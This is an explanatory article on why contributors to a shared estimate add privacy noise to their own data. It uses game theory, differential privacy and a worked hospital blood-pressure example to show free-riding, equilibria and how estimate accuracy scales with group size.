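# Free-riding in shared data: why people who benefit from accurate data still add privacy noise to their own

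## What does it mean to add privacy noise to data one shares?

Privacy noise is a random amount that someone adds to a value so that other people cannot tell what the true value is. A statistician proposed the idea in the 1960s for survey questions that people would rather not answer. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau now use it on the statistics they gather or publish, which makes those statistics less accurate. When many people pool their records into one average or one model (the shared estimate), each person's noise makes the estimate slightly less accurate for everyone who relies on it, while the protection goes to the person who added the noise. Computer scientists and economists have therefore asked what happens when each contributor decides how much noise to add.

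### One reading among a thousand

Suppose a hospital wants to know the average blood pressure of people with a certain kidney disease, to guide their treatment. A thousand patients agree to send a reading. If the readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 225. This natural variance, σ², comes from differences between patients and would exist even if everyone sent their true reading.

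A patient whose blood pressure reading is 150 may not want an insurer or an employer to find out. Before sending the reading to a hospital, she can add a random number drawn from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. If she draws +37, the hospital receives 187. Anyone who sees that figure and knows how she produced it can conclude only that her true reading is probably within about 60 points of it, a range so wide that it reveals almost nothing about her blood pressure.

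If all thousand patients do the same, the positive and negative draws mostly cancel in the average. Variances of independent amounts add up, and averaging n values divides their variance by n. Each noisy reading has a variance of 225 + 900 = 1,125, so the average has a variance of 1.125 and typically misses the true mean by about one point. Without noise, it would typically miss by about half a point. For a group of ten patients, the average would typically miss by nearly 11 points with noise and 5 without. The noise protects each patient's reading just as well in the small group, but the average there is of little use.

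The variance of the estimate, which is its expected squared error if it is not systematically too high or too low, measures how accurate the result is. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) measures each person's contribution by its precision, λ, which is one divided by the variance of the value the person sends. That variance includes both natural variation and added noise. In the hospital example, a true reading has a precision of 1/225 and a noisy one 1/1,125, a fifth as much, so a thousand noisy readings give the hospital as accurate an estimate as two hundred true ones. Precision is highest, at 1/σ², for a reading without noise. It falls towards zero as the noise grows, until the reading adds almost nothing to the estimate.

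The hospital can also use precision to combine readings of unequal quality. If half the patients send true readings and half send noisy ones, a plain average has a variance of 0.675. A precision-weighted average, which gives the noisy records less weight, reduces the variance to 0.375.

Removing names from medical records is simpler than adding noise, but it often fails to protect patients. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recall that matching supposedly anonymous medical records with voter registration lists identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Totals over large groups can also reveal information about individuals. If someone asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it, the difference between the two answers shows whether X has the trait.

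### Randomised response and epsilon

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed adding randomness at the moment a person answers. He was concerned with surveys on sensitive subjects, where some people refuse to take part and others lie. His method uses a spinner that points to "A" with a known probability and to "B" otherwise. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the group she belongs to. A "yes" does not reveal her group, because the interviewer never learns where the spinner stopped. But he knows the odds, so he can estimate the share of people in group A from the share who say yes.

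The spinner makes the survey less efficient. Warner calculated that if half the population belongs to A and the spinner points to A three times in four, the survey needs about 400 people to reach a standard deviation of five percentage points. A direct question would need only about 100 if everybody told the truth, but the spinner is meant for surveys where some people might lie. In one of Warner's examples, 60 per cent of people belong to A, and one in ten of the others falsely claims to. With 1,000 respondents, the direct survey then overestimates A's share by four percentage points on average. A spinner that points to A nine times in ten gives only about a fifth of the direct survey's mean squared error (its variance plus the square of its bias). A spinner set at six in ten reveals far less about each person, but gives more than three times the direct survey's error. Warner assumed in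 these comparisons that everyone would answer truthfully with the spinner, and left that assumption to be tested in actual surveys.

Dwork and Roth describe a version with coins. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the sensitive trait says "yes" with probability 3/4 and someone without it with probability 1/4, the same odds as Warner's spinner set at three in four. If 300 people in 1,000 have the trait, about 400 will say "yes", 225 of them with the trait and 175 without. Doubling the share who say "yes" and subtracting a half recovers the share with the trait, since 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

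The coins also illustrate epsilon (ε), the parameter of differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy set out by Dwork and Roth. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. With the coins, a "yes" is three times as likely from a person with the trait as from a person without it, so e^ε = 3 and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This limits how far an answer can shift anyone's suspicions. An employer who thought there was a one in ten chance that a worker had the trait would, on hearing "yes", have reason to raise that only to one in four. Smaller values of ε mean more noise and stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the answer is pure chance and therefore useless.

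Epsilon limits only the privacy loss that comes from a person's own record. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums. The study harms the smoker, but it would have harmed him just as much if he had not taken part, so differential privacy does not count this as a loss of his privacy. Someone deciding whether to contribute will be affected by the study's conclusions, good or bad, either way, and what she sends changes only how exposed her own record is.

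Noise is usually added to numbers with the Laplace mechanism, which draws it from a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides at a rate set by its scale, b. Its variance is 2b². The scale has to equal the largest change that one person's record could make to the result, divided by the privacy parameter ε. A value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε and the variance is 2/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the variance.

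This is a demanding standard. Suppose every blood pressure reading lies between 80 and 200, and the hospital rescales the readings to run from 0 to 1. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 on that scale, or about 170 points of blood pressure, which is more than the whole range. Laplace noise with a modest standard deviation of 30 points would correspond to an ε of about 5.7. The noise at ε = 1 is so much larger mostly because it has to protect even the most extreme patient, whose reading of 200 an onlooker might otherwise tell apart from a reading of 80.

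### Who adds the noise

So far each patient has added noise to her own reading before sending it, which is called local noise. With central noise, the hospital instead collects the true readings, averages them, and adds noise once to the average before publishing it. For the same ε, central noise distorts the average far less. One patient among n can move the average by only 1/n, so the noise needs a scale of only 1/(nε), which gives it a variance of 2/(n²ε²). With local noise, the variance of the noise in the average is 2/(nε²), which is n times larger.

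For the thousand patients at ε = 1, local noise throws the average off by about 5.4 points. Central noise throws it off by about 0.17 points, less than the roughly half a point caused by natural variation alone.

Central noise requires patients to trust the hospital with their true readings. In *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Joseph Near and David Darais point out that it doesn't protect patients if someone hacks the server that holds the data, and that people often want differential privacy because they distrust the collector. Google and Apple have built systems on local noise for this reason. But local noise makes results less accurate, so Apple's count of which emojis people use is useful only for the most popular ones.

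No formula determines the right ε. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist, said when NIST issued its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025. With local noise, people can also choose the balance themselves instead of leaving it to the collector. If the hospital lets patients set their own noise, a thousand patients decide separately, and each bears all of the privacy loss from sharing her own reading but only part of the harm from an inaccurate average.

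### The estimate as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Street lighting fits this definition well, and so does an average that the hospital publishes in an open journal. A doctor abroad can rely on the average to treat patients without using it up. The hospital cannot stop him, and it cannot withhold the benefit from patients with the disease who sent very noisy readings, or none. Chessa and colleagues treat the results of medical and public-health research as a public good that serves contributors and non-contributors alike. The contributors together produce accuracy, which comes in degrees, so the question is usually how much of it they produce.

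Some groups keep their results to themselves. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, model organisations such as hospitals that study rare diseases, each with too few patients to learn much alone. In their model, only those who join the pool benefit from the estimate. Economists would call the estimate a club good, because the group can exclude outsiders but one member's use leaves no less for the rest. Exclusion gives people a reason to join that a published result does not. It gives them less reason to send accurate data once they have joined, since a member who sends a heavily blurred record receives the same estimate as everyone else unless the group sets a minimum accuracy.

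Free-riding means contributing less than would be best for the group while enjoying what the others contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, people have an incentive to free-ride when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when a member probably loses more by contributing than she gains, and when her choice has little effect on theirs. The thousand patients meet all three conditions if they care at all about privacy. Suppose everyone is adding noise with a standard deviation of 30, and one patient decides to send her true reading instead. She gives up her privacy, but the variance of the plain average falls only from 1.125 to 1.1241, an improvement no doctor could detect. If all thousand patients had sent their true readings, the variance would have fallen to 0.225.

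### A game for two

Suppose two patients, Ana and Tom, each send a reading, either true or with added noise. A true reading has a variance of 4 and a noisy one 12, and the variance of a plain average of the two readings is a quarter of the sum of their variances. Both patients depend on the average, so each has a loss equal to its variance. A contributor also loses something by revealing data at a given precision or ε, and here sending a true reading adds 3 to the sender's loss. The table gives the total losses for every combination of choices, so lower is better.

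| | Tom sends his true reading | Tom adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana sends her true reading** | Ana 5, Tom 5 | Ana 7, Tom 4 |
| **Ana adds noise** | Ana 4, Tom 7 | Ana 6, Tom 6 |

If Tom sends his true reading, Ana's cost is 5 if she does the same and 4 if she adds noise. If Tom adds noise, her cost is 7 with a true reading and 6 with a noisy one. She does better with noise in both cases, and so does Tom. Both adding noise is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no one can gain by changing only their own choice, and it is the only one in this table. The social optimum is the set of choices that minimises the total cost to all participants. Here, that means both send true readings, for a total cost of 10, compared with 12 in the equilibrium. This game is an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

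When Ana drops her noise, the variance falls by 2, which saves her 2 and saves the pair 4. If her privacy cost is below 2, she sends a true reading unprompted. If it is above 4, adding noise is best for the pair too, so she isn't free-riding. Between 2 and 4, she adds noise even though the pair would be better off without it. The ratio between these two thresholds grows with the size of the group. In the hospital, one patient who drops her noise saves herself 0.0009 and saves all thousand patients 0.9 in total, so any privacy cost between those figures leads her to add noise that the group would be better off without.

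*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, measures how much a group loses in this way by dividing the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the cost of the social optimum. This ratio is the price of anarchy. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. The price of anarchy measures how much worse than the optimum an equilibrium can be, and the price of stability measures how much worse it must be (lecture notes for *NETS 412*, University of Pennsylvania).

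The table has a single equilibrium, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 12/10, or 1.2. They differ if the average is useful only when both readings are true, so that each patient has a cost of 2 from inaccuracy in that case and 6 in every other. If Tom sends his true reading, Ana then has no reason to add noise, because her cost would rise from 5 to 6. If he adds noise, she does better to add it too, because a true reading would cost her 9 instead of 6. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to send true readings, and also for both to add noise. The price of stability is 1, since the better equilibrium is also the optimum, while the price of anarchy is still 1.2. A group in that position needs a way to settle on the better equilibrium, whereas Ana and Tom in the original table would go back to adding noise even after agreeing not to.

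Even with only two patients, individual and shared interests conflict. Ana and Tom both want an accurate average, and both would prefer a loss of 5 to a loss of 6. Yet whatever Tom sends, Ana's loss is smaller if she blurs her own reading, and the same is true for Tom. The table allows only two choices, but a real contributor can add any amount of noise, and predicting how much she would add takes a fuller model. Whether people in experiments behave as such models predict is a separate question.

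## Why add noise if everyone gains from accurate data?

Ana and Tom could give either a true reading or a noisy one, but real patients could add any amount of noise. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) models people who choose how much noise to add and who all want an accurate result. An analyst wants to learn how something private, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, depends on public facts like age and gender. The private data could also be film ratings, which people might blur because the ratings could reveal their politics. Chessa and colleagues reduced the task to estimating a single average, as the hospital does with its blood pressure readings.

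### The choice each patient faces

Each patient picks a precision λ from 0, which is the same as not taking part, to 1/σ², which means reporting her true reading. The hospital then computes a precision-weighted average, whose variance is one divided by the sum of all the patients' precisions.

A patient tries to minimise the following cost:

c·λ^p + 1/(sum of all precisions)

The first part is her privacy loss. The weight c measures how much she minds revealing her reading, and the exponent p measures how steeply this loss rises as the reading becomes more precise. If p is 2, doubling the precision quadruples the loss. The second part is the variance of the average, which harms every patient equally. Because both parts are in the same unit, c also determines how much inaccuracy she would accept to keep her reading blurred.

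The hospital pays nobody, so patients contribute only because they want the result. Chessa and colleagues deliberately left out money, citing a survey in which only about a quarter of people would accept payment for their personal information.

### What she chooses and what would be best

If a patient raises her precision slightly, her privacy cost rises at a rate of c·p·λ^(p−1). The variance falls at a rate of one divided by the square of the total precision, so extra precision helps less when the average is already accurate. She does best where the two rates are equal. If all n patients have the same c and p, they all choose the same λ, the total precision is nλ, and

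c·p·λ^(p−1) = 1/(nλ)²

Solving for λ gives the precision at the Nash equilibrium, a formula that Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, in *A Short Paper on the Incentives to Share Private Information*, derive:

λ* = (1/(c·p·n²))^(1/(p+1))

Now suppose someone could set everybody's noise so as to minimise the total cost of all n patients. Extra precision from one patient still costs only that patient, but it lowers the variance for all n of them. The right-hand side is therefore n times larger:

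c·p·λ^(p−1) = n/(nλ)²

The precision at the social optimum is then (1/(c·p·n))^(1/(p+1)). The equilibrium formula is the same except that it has n² in place of n, so the optimal precision is n^(1/(p+1)) times the equilibrium precision. As in Ana and Tom's game, each patient weighs her full privacy loss against only her own share of the gain in accuracy, which is now 1/n of the total.

Neither formula applies above 1/σ², because a patient cannot send anything more precise than her true reading. When a formula gives a higher value, she adds no noise.

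### Ten patients

Suppose ten patients have a rare disease, and their readings are in units that make σ² equal to 1. Let c be 1 and p be 2.

| | Precision of each record | Standard deviation of added noise | Variance of the average | Privacy cost per person | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 0.171 | 2.2 | 0.585 | 0.029 | 0.614 |
| **Social optimum** | 0.368 | 1.3 | 0.271 | 0.136 | 0.407 |
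| **No noise** | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 1.100 |

At the equilibrium, each patient's total loss is about 1.5 times what it would be at the optimum. She has protected her privacy well, but the average she relies on has more than twice the variance it would have at the optimum.

No patient can do better by changing her precision from 0.171 on her own. If she raises it by 0.01, her privacy harm rises by 0.0035 and the variance falls by 0.0034, so she ends up slightly worse off. The ten patients together would gain 0.034 from the lower variance, about ten times her added privacy harm.

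An agreement to stick to the optimum would not hold by itself either. Suppose all ten have promised a precision of 0.368, and one of them cuts hers to 0.044 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 4.6. Her privacy cost almost disappears, while the variance rises only from 0.271 to 0.298, so her total cost falls from 0.407 to about 0.300. The total cost for each of the other nine rises to 0.433, so together they lose more than twice what she gains.

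If all ten patients send their true readings, as in the bottom row of the table, the average is as accurate as it can be, but each patient's total loss is 1.1, far more than when they free-ride on one another. Privacy losses are real harms, and the social optimum counts them. Even at the optimum, these patients add noise with more variance than their readings naturally have. The problem is the excess noise from free-riding, which raises the standard deviation from the optimal 1.3 to 2.2. Forbidding noise would hurt this group, but a milder rule that sets a minimum precision can help.

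If the privacy concern c is below 0.05, the ten patients do best as a group when they all send true readings, but each chooses to do so only if c is 0.005 or less. Between those values, all the noise they add is free-riding. A ban on noise would leave them better off than free choice for any c between 0.005 and about 0.32. Above that, they would lose more from reduced privacy than they would gain from better accuracy.

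### Why there is only one equilibrium

Ana and Tom's game had two equilibria when the average was useful only if both readings were true. Ioannidis and Loiseau proved that the noise-choosing game has only one equilibrium in which the group gets a usable estimate. Their proof uses a potential function, a single quantity for the whole group. When one person changes her choice, this quantity changes by exactly as much as her own cost does.

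For the ten patients, the potential is the sum of everybody's privacy costs plus the variance, counted once. If one patient adds less noise, her privacy cost goes up, the variance goes down, and the other nine privacy costs stay the same, so the potential changes by the same amount as her own total cost. At the potential's lowest point, no patient can lower her cost by changing her noise, because that would lower the potential further. The potential is also strictly convex, so its graph is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, which is the equilibrium, and no other dips where the group could get stuck.

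The group's total cost is the same sum, except that it counts the variance n times instead of once. The ten patients therefore add as much noise as a planner would choose for them if only one of the ten benefited from the average.

Ioannidis and Loiseau add that if people take turns switching to whatever is best for them at the time, they approach the equilibrium from any starting point with a finite variance. Suppose the ten patients start at the optimum. The first cuts her precision to 0.044. The second faces a slightly less accurate average and cuts his to 0.054, and so on until the tenth, who cuts hers only to 0.27. The variance is now 0.74, higher than at the equilibrium, so the first patient does better by raising her precision to 0.21. After more rounds they all settle at 0.171, so the agreement has collapsed, but they still send usable data.

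An exception arises when the hospital wants to know more than an average. To learn how blood pressure depends on age and weight at once, it needs several records, because a single one cannot separate the two effects. If nobody else sends anything, one patient's record is useless and she may as well stay out too, so everyone staying out is also an equilibrium. Ioannidis and Loiseau call such equilibria trivial. They disappear if the hospital limits the noise people may add, or if enough participants send usable data regardless of what others do. They do not arise with a single average, because one record is enough for a rough estimate. Chessa and colleagues point out that this holds even if a missing estimate is not infinitely bad, as long as it is worse for a patient than the loss of privacy from sending something.

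### How the game differs from the textbook one

Economics courses usually teach free-riding with a starker game. In CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, farmers decide whether to pay towards an irrigation project that benefits them all, and each makes more money by not paying, whatever the others do. In a version from UC San Diego lecture slides, players keep their chips or give them to a common fund, and each chip in the fund pays every player a fraction of its value. If the fraction is 0.4 and there are ten players, someone who gives a chip loses 0.6 of a chip, while the group receives 4 chips in total. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives all their chips.

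In the noise-choosing game, neither extreme holds. The optimum is not full disclosure, and the equilibrium is not silence. A patient's best choice also depends on what the others send:

| What the other nine patients send | Her best precision | Standard deviation of her noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.794 | 0.5 |
| Records with precision 0.171 | 0.171 | 2.2 |
| Records with precision 0.368 | 0.044 | 4.6 |
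| True readings | 0.006 | 12.7 |

If nobody else contributes, she sends a fairly accurate reading for her own benefit. The more accurate the others' readings are, the less hers would improve the average, so she adds more noise. If all nine others send true readings, she sends almost pure noise. Sending pure noise is never her best choice, though, because a very small amount of precision gives up almost no privacy and always improves the average a little. Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues call this result "partial free-riding" in *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (2020).

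*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (University of Pisa, 2017) models two households that each decide how much to spend on a shared good. If both are wealthy enough, both contribute, but they still provide too little. Under the Samuelson rule, the standard test for the right amount, everyone's benefits from one more unit should add up to the cost of that unit. Each household stops when its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost, so the two benefits add up to twice the cost. For the ten patients, the benefits of a little more precision add up to ten times the loss of privacy it requires.

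### When some patients worry more than others

People differ in how much they mind revealing their health data, which c measures. At the equilibrium, a little more precision brings the same gain whoever supplies it, and each patient stops where the harm to her privacy from supplying a little more equals that gain. A patient with a higher c stops sooner. If p is 2, her precision is inversely proportional to her c, so a patient who minds four times as much sends a record with a quarter of the precision. Chessa and colleagues proved that, in general, more concerned people contribute less precision, but nobody contributes zero.

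Suppose five of the ten patients are relaxed about privacy, with a c of 0.5, and the other five are worried, with a c of 2. The relaxed patients choose a precision of 0.295 and the worried ones 0.074, so the relaxed half supplies four-fifths of the total. The variance is 0.543 for everyone, but the relaxed patients bear four times as much privacy cost, 0.043 against 0.011, even though each unit of precision bothers them less. Their total cost is 0.586, against 0.554 for the worried patients, who do better because they rely on the precision others supply.

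Ioannidis and Loiseau show that everyone's precision is higher at the social optimum than at equilibrium by the same factor, n^(1/(p+1)), as long as nobody reaches the precision of a reading with no added noise. That factor is 2.15 here, so the relaxed patients would still supply four-fifths of the precision. Both groups would be better off, but the worried patients would gain more. Their cost would fall from 0.554 to 0.302, and that of the relaxed patients from 0.586 to 0.454.

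With more extreme differences, some people are worse off at the optimum. Suppose one patient has a c of 10 and the other nine have a c of 1,000. At the equilibrium, the first patient supplies most of the precision and has a cost of 3.85, while the others have a cost of 2.65 each. At the optimum, the others' costs fall to 1.28 each, but hers rises to 6.84 because she has to reveal far more than she would choose to. The optimum minimises the group's total cost, so it may require a sacrifice from whoever minds sharing least. She would have good reason to refuse unless the others compensated her.

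Patients may also differ in how much they need the average. Someone who cares twice as much about accuracy chooses the same noise as someone with half the privacy concern, so the same calculation covers both. A healthy volunteer with no use for the result has no reason in this model to send data, and would have to be motivated by goodwill or payment.

Unequal concerns also affect how the hospital should combine the records. If people's noise is fixed, the precision-weighted average has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted average. When people set their own noise, it is still the best choice if their privacy costs have the same p and differ only in c, but it may not be if p differs as well. Gast and colleagues showed this, correcting Ioannidis and Loiseau's 2013 conclusion that it is still the best choice when people set their own noise. In their counterexamples, weights that would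 be slightly worse for fixed data led the less generous contributors to send more precise records, and the average improved overall. The gains were very small, so a hospital would lose little by keeping the standard weights.

### What the result depends on

The uniqueness of the equilibrium depends on the privacy cost rising ever more steeply (p greater than 1). If p equals 1, each extra unit of precision adds the same amount to a patient's privacy cost however much she has already revealed, and the equilibrium fixes only the total precision. With c equal to 1, that total is 1. Ten patients could each contribute a precision of 0.1, or one could send her true reading while the other nine send nothing. Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2021) show in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* that all such equilibria produce equally accurate estimates,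 but they divide the burden very differently, and some people can become pure free-riders. If c differs between patients, only those with the lowest c send anything.

Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how one measures the loss of privacy. When the noise is large compared with the natural variation, precision is roughly proportional to the square of ε. If privacy loss is proportional to ε, as Bassily and colleagues assume, it therefore rises fastest when precision is low and then flattens out. With a precision-weighted average, this can produce an equilibrium in which one patient supplies useful data and the others supply none. Bassily and colleagues use a plain average and get a single equilibrium for any given group. The finding that everyone contributes something therefore depends partly on the shape of the privacy-loss curve, which Ioannidis, Loiseau and Chessa's team chose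 because it is reasonable and easy to work with, and did not estimate from data.

It also matters that a patient's privacy cost barely rises with the first bit of precision. Chessa and colleagues consider this assumption realistic but not strictly necessary, and say that it greatly simplifies the analysis. Without it, some patients would send nothing. At the ten-patient equilibrium, a little more precision is worth about 0.34 per unit to each patient, so anyone whose privacy cost starts rising faster than that would drop out. A fixed cost of taking part can also keep patients out. Suppose the hospital keeps a list of participants, and being on it reveals that a person has the disease. Contributing lowers each of the ten patients' own cost only from 0.650 to 0.614, so a patient whose cost of appearing on the list exceeds 0.036 does better to stay out while the other nine keep contributing.

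The model also assumes that patients know one another's privacy costs and can work out the equilibrium in advance. Real patients don't know this about strangers, but each one only needs to know the total precision of the other records, which the hospital could publish as the records come in. Gast and colleagues give two further reasons not to worry much about this assumption. People who keep adjusting to what they see tend to approach the equilibrium anyway, and in a large group the actual mix of privacy concerns will be close to what one would expect from the population. Roussillon and colleagues found that the game keeps its basic structure when people do not know one another's characteristics.

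Finally, the hospital can weight the records correctly only if it knows how much noise each patient added. Gast and colleagues suggest one way to guarantee this, in which the hospital's own database holds the true readings, adds the amount of noise each patient has chosen, and passes only the noisy values to the researchers. If patients add the noise at home, the hospital has to trust the amounts they report. A patient who cares only about her privacy and the average gains nothing by lying, since the wrong weight makes the average worse for her too. But Roussillon and colleagues point out that if the hospital rewards people for precise data, they have a motive to overstate their precision. Some people may also not know how precise their data are. Gast and colleagues leave open whether some way of combining the records would lead people to report their precision truthfully.

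A plain average avoids the problem, because the hospital doesn't need to know anyone's noise. If all ten patients have the same privacy concerns, it leads to the same equilibrium, a precision of 0.171 each. But 0.171 is now a patient's best choice whatever the others do, since her noise adds the same amount to the variance however accurate their records are. A plain average does worse when concerns differ. Suppose nine patients have a c of 1 and the tenth has a c of 1,000. A precision-weighted average gives the tenth record almost no weight, and the variance is 0.61. With a plain average, that very noisy record counts as much as any other, and the variance is 1.11. Roussillon and colleagues show that with a plain average, a single patient with strong enough privacy concerns can make the estimate arbitrarily inaccurate.

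## Does the shared estimate improve as more people contribute?

When a new patient sends a reading, the hospital has one more record to average, but existing patients respond to the better average by adding more noise to their own readings. In the basic noise-choosing game, the average still improves, but the added noise cancels most of the gain.

In the earlier example of ten patients, with σ² and c equal to 1 and p equal to 2, each patient sends a record with a precision of 0.171, for a total of 1.710. If an eleventh patient joins and everyone settles at the new equilibrium, she sends a record with a precision of 0.160. The other ten lower theirs to the same level, which removes 0.105 from the total. Total precision therefore rises by only 0.055, about a third of what she contributed.

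### From ten patients to a thousand

The same formulas give the results for larger groups:

| Patients | Standard deviation of each patient's noise at equilibrium | Variance at equilibrium | Variance at the social optimum | Variance without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 2.2 | 0.585 | 0.271 | 0.100 |
| **100** | 5.1 | 0.271 | 0.0585 | 0.010 |
| **1,000** | 11.2 | 0.126 | 0.0126 | 0.001 |

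The average improves slowly as more patients contribute. With a hundred times as many patients, the variance at equilibrium falls by a factor of 4.6, compared with 100 if nobody added noise. A hundred patients who each choose their own noise get an average exactly as accurate as ten patients who cooperate. In the group of a thousand, each patient's noise is eleven times as large as the natural spread of the readings, so the hospital can learn almost nothing from a single record.

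Multiplying the equilibrium precision by n and inverting it gives the general rule. The variance at equilibrium is

(c·p)^(1/(p+1)) · n^(−(p−1)/(p+1))

When the noise in each record is fixed, the variance falls as 1/n, so twice as many records halve it. When people choose their own noise, the exponent depends on p:

| p | Variance at equilibrium falls as | Increase in group size that halves the variance |
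|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^(−1/21) | about 2 million times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 10 | n^(−9/11) | 2.3 times |
| Fixed noise | n^(−1) | 2 times |

A high p helps because it makes the loss of privacy from a low-precision record very small. If p is 10, a patient who shares a record with a precision of 0.5 loses only about a thousandth of the privacy she would lose by sharing her true reading. She has little to gain by blurring it further, so she doesn't cut her precision much as the group grows. If p is close to 1, even a very blurred record still causes a loss of privacy worth avoiding, so she keeps cutting her precision.

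Free-riding explains only part of why the variance falls more slowly than 1/n. A planner minimizing total cost would also let each patient add more noise as the group grew, because accuracy would depend less on any one patient's data. At this social optimum, the variance falls as n^(−p/(p+1)). When p is 2, that is n^(−2/3), which is slower than 1/n but much faster than the n^(−1/3) at equilibrium.

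Ten true readings give a variance of 0.1. To match that accuracy, the hospital would need 45 patients if they cooperated, but 2,000 if each chose their own noise. Roussillon and colleagues conclude that researchers planning for a given accuracy should recruit more participants if the participants control the quality of their own data.

### The general result

The slow improvement might depend on the simplicity of the hospital's average. Roussillon and colleagues study regressions on attributes such as age and weight. Each patient knows her own attributes and the distribution from which everyone's are drawn, but not any other patient's attributes. She chooses a rule that sets her precision for every combination of attributes she might have, and she judges the accuracy of the result by what she expects the others to send. They prove that in a large group, with high probability, the equilibrium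 is nearly the same as when everyone knows all the patients' attributes.

The model also covers cases where harm grows faster or slower as the estimate becomes less accurate. The harm is proportional to the estimate's variance raised to a power q, which can take different values. In the hospital example, q is 1, so doubling the variance doubles the harm. If q is 2, doubling the variance quadruples the harm.

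If everyone has the same privacy cost, each person's precision falls as n^(−(1+q)/(p+q)) and the variance of the shared estimate falls as n^(−(p−1)/(p+q)). A higher q makes the improvement slower. Someone with a high q cares a lot about a bad estimate but very little about small errors, so she sees little point in improving an estimate that is already fairly accurate. With p and q both equal to 2, the variance falls as n^(−1/4), and the hospital needs sixteen times as many patients to halve it.

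Because people's privacy costs need not all follow one formula, the main theorem of Roussillon and colleagues assumes only that everybody's cost rises at least as steeply as one power of the precision and at most as steeply as another, and that nobody's cost is vanishingly small or unboundedly large. If the two powers are 2 and 3 and q is 1, the variance falls at least as fast as n^(−1/3) and at most as fast as n^(−5/9). If everyone had a p of 3, it would fall as n^(−1/2), so the second limit allows a slightly faster fall than one would expect. Roussillon and colleagues leave open whether this difference comes from their method of proof or from the variety of costs they allow. In every case the variance falls more slowly than 1/n.

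They find the same rates when the analyst ignores precision and weights all records equally, under the same conditions on costs. In such a plain average, the patient with very strong privacy concerns can reduce accuracy more, but she does not change the rate. Under other assumptions about privacy costs, a plain average can get worse as people join. This can happen in groups that keep their results to themselves.

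### When the average stops improving

If p is 1, the privacy cost is linear, and Roussillon and colleagues show that the estimate then stops improving altogether. For a simple average, two lines are enough to prove it. Patients go on revealing more until the harm from a little more precision, c, equals the gain from it:

c = 1/(total precision)²

total precision = c^(−1/2)

The number of patients does not appear in the formula for total precision. If c is 1, the total is 1, the precision of a single true reading, whether there are ten patients or ten million. If c is 0.01, the total is 10. Ten patients would then all send their true readings, but an eleventh would not improve the estimate, because either she would send nothing or the others would add just enough noise to their records to offset what she sends.

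An estimation method is consistent if its estimates get arbitrarily close to the truth as data accumulate. The precision-weighted average is consistent when the noise in each record is fixed, but not when people choose their own noise. Free-riding is the only cause, because at the social optimum the total precision would be the square root of n/c, which grows without limit as n increases. With c equal to 1 and a thousand patients, the variance would be 0.032 at the optimum, against 1 at the equilibrium.

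How seriously to take this result depends on how likely it is that the burden of contributing rises linearly with precision. This is quite natural when the burden is effort. If a patient measures her blood pressure several times and sends the average, its precision grows in proportion to the number of measurements, and each one takes her the same few minutes. For privacy, it depends on how the loss relates to ε. The precision of a very noisy record is roughly proportional to ε², so a privacy loss that rises with the square of ε is almost linear in precision, and the estimate stalls. For p to equal 2, as in the hospital example, the loss would have to rise with the fourth power of ε.

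However, the estimate stalls only if nearly everyone's cost is linear. Suppose half of a thousand patients have a linear cost and the other half have a p of 2, all with c equal to 1. At the equilibrium, a little more precision is worth 0.025 per unit to each patient but would cost the linear half 1 per unit, so they send nothing. The other 500 contribute as they would on their own, which gives a variance of 0.159. That is higher than the 0.126 if all thousand had a p of 2, but it keeps falling as the group grows.

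A fixed burden of taking part can also stop the improvement, even when p is 2. Each patient gains 0.036 by contributing in a group of ten, but only 0.0014 in a group of a hundred and 0.00006 in a group of a thousand. If filling in the consent form is a burden of 0.001 for each patient, about 125 patients contribute and the variance settles near 0.25, however many more the hospital invites. The models of Roussillon, Gast and their colleagues leave out such burdens, so their rates are probably too favourable for large groups.

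### Who sends nothing

A linear cost keeps out all but the least worried patients, and if the hospital runs a regression, it can also keep people out because of their attributes. Suppose the hospital wants to fit a straight line to show how blood pressure rises with age, and its patients are between 30 and 80. The records of the youngest and oldest patients do most to determine the line's slope, so a statistician who could choose whom to measure would pick only people aged 30 and 80. This choice is called an optimal design.

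Roussillon and colleagues prove that under linear costs, people at equilibrium spread precision across attributes in the same proportions as an optimal design. A 55-year-old therefore sends nothing and becomes a pure free-rider, even if she minds sharing no more than anyone else, because her record would improve the line less than an 80-year-old's for the same loss of privacy. The patients at the two ends of the age range supply all the data, but too little of it.

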